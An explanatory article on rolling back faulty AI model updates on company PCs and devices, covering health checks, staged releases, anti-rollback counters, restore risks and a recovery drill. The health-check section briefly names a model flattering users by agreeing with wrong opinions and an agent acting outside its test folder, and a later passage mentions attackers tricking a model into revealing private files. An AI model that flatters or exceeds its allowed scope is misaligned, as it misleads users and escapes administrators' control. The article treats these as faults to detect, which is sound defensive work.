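An administrator may only want to stop an AI agent. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) previewed a policy that can block PCs running banned agents from accessing company systems. Microsoft is also introducing limits on which files and networks approved agents can use. These controls contain a misbehaving agent but do not provide a better version.

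### What a model's health check has to measure

A device that stores both the old and new models can switch back automatically if the new one fails a health check. A faulty model can start normally, so the check has to examine its answers.

A check of a model that summarises email should run it on messages whose correct summaries are known, and count false statements and unnecessary refusals. It should also test for flattery by giving the model a wrong opinion and seeing whether it agrees. An agent should be given a trial task in a test folder, with a count of any actions it takes outside that folder. Speed and memory use matter too, since an accurate model may still be useless if it takes a minute to answer.

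Detecting a small change in error rate takes many test cases. Suppose the old model makes a false statement in 2% of summaries and the new one in 4%. In 200 summaries, the expected counts are four and eight, a difference that could easily arise by chance. In 2,000 summaries, they are 40 and 80. The typical chance variation in the difference is then about √(40 + 80), or 11, so a gap of 40 would be strong evidence of a fault.

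Generating 2,000 test summaries at five seconds each would occupy a laptop for almost three hours. It makes more sense to run the large test once for each type of chip before release, then have every laptop run perhaps 20 cases to catch a damaged file or a problem with its own hardware. It is also better to decide centrally whether to roll back. If each laptop decided for itself and 1% of the checks gave false alarms, 20 laptops in a fleet of 2,000 would roll back a sound model at every update.

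Users' ratings are a poor substitute for these tests, since a check based on approval might well have passed the flattering GPT-4o.

### Releasing to a few machines first

Releasing an update in stages reduces the number of machines that need repair if it is faulty. If a company with 2,000 laptops first installs an update on 20 of them and all 20 crash, one technician can repair them in under seven hours at 20 minutes each. Repairing all 2,000 would take the technician 667 hours. CrowdStrike has released its channel files in stages since the outage, and Microsoft is releasing Windows 11 version 26H2 over several months. According to its *Windows message center*, Microsoft started with people who had asked for early updates and is withholding the version from PCs with a known incompatibility.

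A small first stage catches crashes better than rare wrong answers. If 20 laptops each produce 30 summaries a day, that makes 600 a day. A fault that affects one summary in 10,000 would appear about once every 17 days, and somebody would still have to notice it.

Security updates leave less time for testing. AI is helping attackers and defenders find flaws faster, and Microsoft's *Rethinking Windows management for modern IT* (2026) recommends that PCs have the latest security update within three days of release. The default deadline for installing it is now one day. A company can still test the update on a few machines first, but can't watch them for two weeks. Model updates could go out more slowly if they were separate from security updates, but a new version of Phi Silica can depend on the monthly Windows package.

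### A channel that reaches every machine

Anyone who can correct every machine at once can also break them all, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. An attacker who took over a remote restore system could roll 2,000 laptops back three days, erasing their users' latest work and possibly removing security fixes.

Digital signatures keep outsiders from adding their own repairs. A company can also require two administrators to approve a restore, and limit how many machines it can affect each hour. A limit of 100 laptops an hour would give staff time to notice an attack and stop it, but a genuine restore of 2,000 laptops would take 20 hours.

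Quick Machine Recovery arguably adds little risk from bad updates, because Windows Update can already change almost any PC it serves, and a PC that can't start has less to lose from a faulty repair. The risk from theft is harder to dismiss. *BitUnlocker* (Leviev, 2025) describes how someone with a stolen laptop can open the recovery environment without a password, and how flaws in it could expose BitLocker's secrets. Microsoft fixed those flaws, but a recovery environment that can unlock the disk remains an attractive target. Requiring a PIN at start-up gives better protection, but somebody would presumably have to type it before an automatic repair could reach the disk.

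### When a device rejects the old version

Anti-rollback protection stops attackers from reinstalling old software with known flaws. The maker gives each release a security number, *s*, and the device stores a counter, *c*, that can only go up. Some devices keep the counter in fuses on the chip, which can't be reset once blown. The device runs a release only if *s* ≥ *c*. After a release starts successfully, the device raises *c* to *s* if *s* is higher.

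This causes trouble when the only good model is in a package with a known flaw:

| Package | Model | Known security flaw | Security number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Yes | 5 |
| B | Faulty | No | 6 |
| C, built afterwards | Good | No | 6 |

Once a device has run package B, its counter is 6, so it rejects package A. The maker has to build and test package C, which combines the old model with the new security code. Until package C is ready, the safest choice may be to switch off the feature that uses the model.

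The maker can avoid the conflict by shipping the model separately, with its own version number. Replacing the model then leaves the security fix in place. But sometimes the old model is unsafe, for example because attackers have learned to trick it into revealing private files. The maker would then want to block that model too.

Another option is to wait a few days before raising the counter, so that the device can still return to the old release while people test the new one. An attacker could also roll the device back during those days. That risk is probably acceptable for a robot in a locked factory, but less so for a phone that somebody could steal.

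Point-in-time restore poses a similar problem on Windows. Microsoft warns that a restore might remove recent security updates and tells users to install the latest ones afterwards. If one of those updates caused the fault, the PC could reinstall it, so an administrator should pause that update before restoring the PC.

### Storage, privacy and customers' control

Restore points can use up to 2% of a PC's disk by default, or about 10 gigabytes on a 512-gigabyte laptop. Windows deletes them early if space runs short, so a nearly full laptop may have none. A company can save space by keeping the old model on an office server instead of on every laptop.

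Finding faults requires information from users' machines. Crash reports can reveal what software a person uses, and examples of bad summaries may contain private email. The maker can collect less private information by gathering only the results of fixed tests and asking volunteers for real examples. But it would then learn less about unusual faults, which its own tests are most likely to miss.

A restore can also erase records that a company has to keep, such as logs of who opened a file. Sending logs to another machine as they are written protects them. Microsoft advises organisations to review the risk of losing records before a restore, and to check afterwards that security tools and management programs still work.

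Many companies don't want a supplier to change their PCs without permission, which is probably why Quick Machine Recovery is off by default on managed machines. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's update service for organisations, now lets administrators approve these repairs automatically or one at a time. *More control for Windows Autopatch updates*, a repost of Microsoft's notice, gives 15 October 2026 as the expected end of the rollout. Manual approval gives the company more control but requires someone to be available with a working computer. One compromise is to approve repairs in advance for PCs that can't start and keep manual approval for everything else.

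### A recovery drill for one company

A company can test its rollback with a drill. The example here is an invented company that uses a hosted assistant, 2,000 laptops with a 4-gigabyte local model, and 50 inspection devices with no network connection. All the numbers and time limits in the drill are assumptions that a real company would replace with its own.

| | Hosted assistant | 2,000 laptops | 50 isolated devices |
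|---|---|---|---|
| What to revert | Model version and system prompt | Local model, then a simulated failure to start | Model, from a signed USB drive |
| Keys and access | Administrator's login | Intune login, BitLocker keys | Device passwords, disk keys, building passes |
| People | One administrator, one tester | Ten technicians at work at any time | Two technicians |
| What to time | Decision until all new chats use the old version | Decision until 98% of laptops use the old model | Decision until the last device passes its test |
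| Failure | Over 30 minutes, or more than 2 wrong answers in 50 | Over 24 hours, or more than 25 of 100 sampled laptops can't get online for repair | Over 10 hours, or any device rejects the old model |

For the hosted assistant, the administrator selects the previous model version and restores the prompt used with it. The tester then asks 50 questions with known answers. If the provider no longer offers the old version, the drill fails and the company needs a different fallback. Somebody should also try to list every file the assistant changed the day before, because the company would need that list to find the damage after a real fault.

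The administrator changes the setting that selects the local model on the laptops. If the laptops have kept the old model, most should switch to it when they next connect. If they haven't, they have to download a total of 8 terabytes, which would take almost 18 hours over a one-gigabit office connection even at full speed.

The company should test its health check at the same time by having technicians load a deliberately faulty model onto five spare laptops. The model should start normally but get half the test questions wrong. If any of the laptops keeps it, the check isn't working.

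To prepare for a crash like CrowdStrike's, technicians pick 100 laptops at random, including some in employees' homes. They look up each laptop's recovery key, open the recovery environment and select Quick Machine Recovery. There will be no repair to find, but the attempt shows whether the laptop can get online. Microsoft also offers a test mode that simulates the whole repair. It works only on PCs enrolled in an early-testing programme, so the company should use spare laptops for it.

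Suppose 25 of the 100 can't get online. That suggests 500 laptops across the company would need a visit, which would take ten technicians nearly 17 hours at 20 minutes each. Because this is a sample, the true share could plausibly be from 17% to 35%, or about 11 to 23 hours of work. Ten technicians could repair 720 laptops in 24 hours, or 36% of the fleet, so 25 failures in the sample is about the most the company can accept. Keeping ten technicians at work for 24 hours takes 30 people on eight-hour shifts.

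The technicians should look up the keys as if the company's main directory server had crashed too. If they can't find two of the 100 keys, about 40 laptops in the fleet probably have the same problem. Rebuilding those at two hours each would add about 80 hours of work.

The isolated devices need a visit in any case. Two technicians should finish all 50 in a little over eight hours, but they should try one spare device first, in case its version counter blocks the old model. They also need the passwords and disk keys on paper or on a device that works offline.

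Afterwards, the company has to return the machines to the current version. It should time this step too, because after a real fault it would have to install the corrected release on the same machines.
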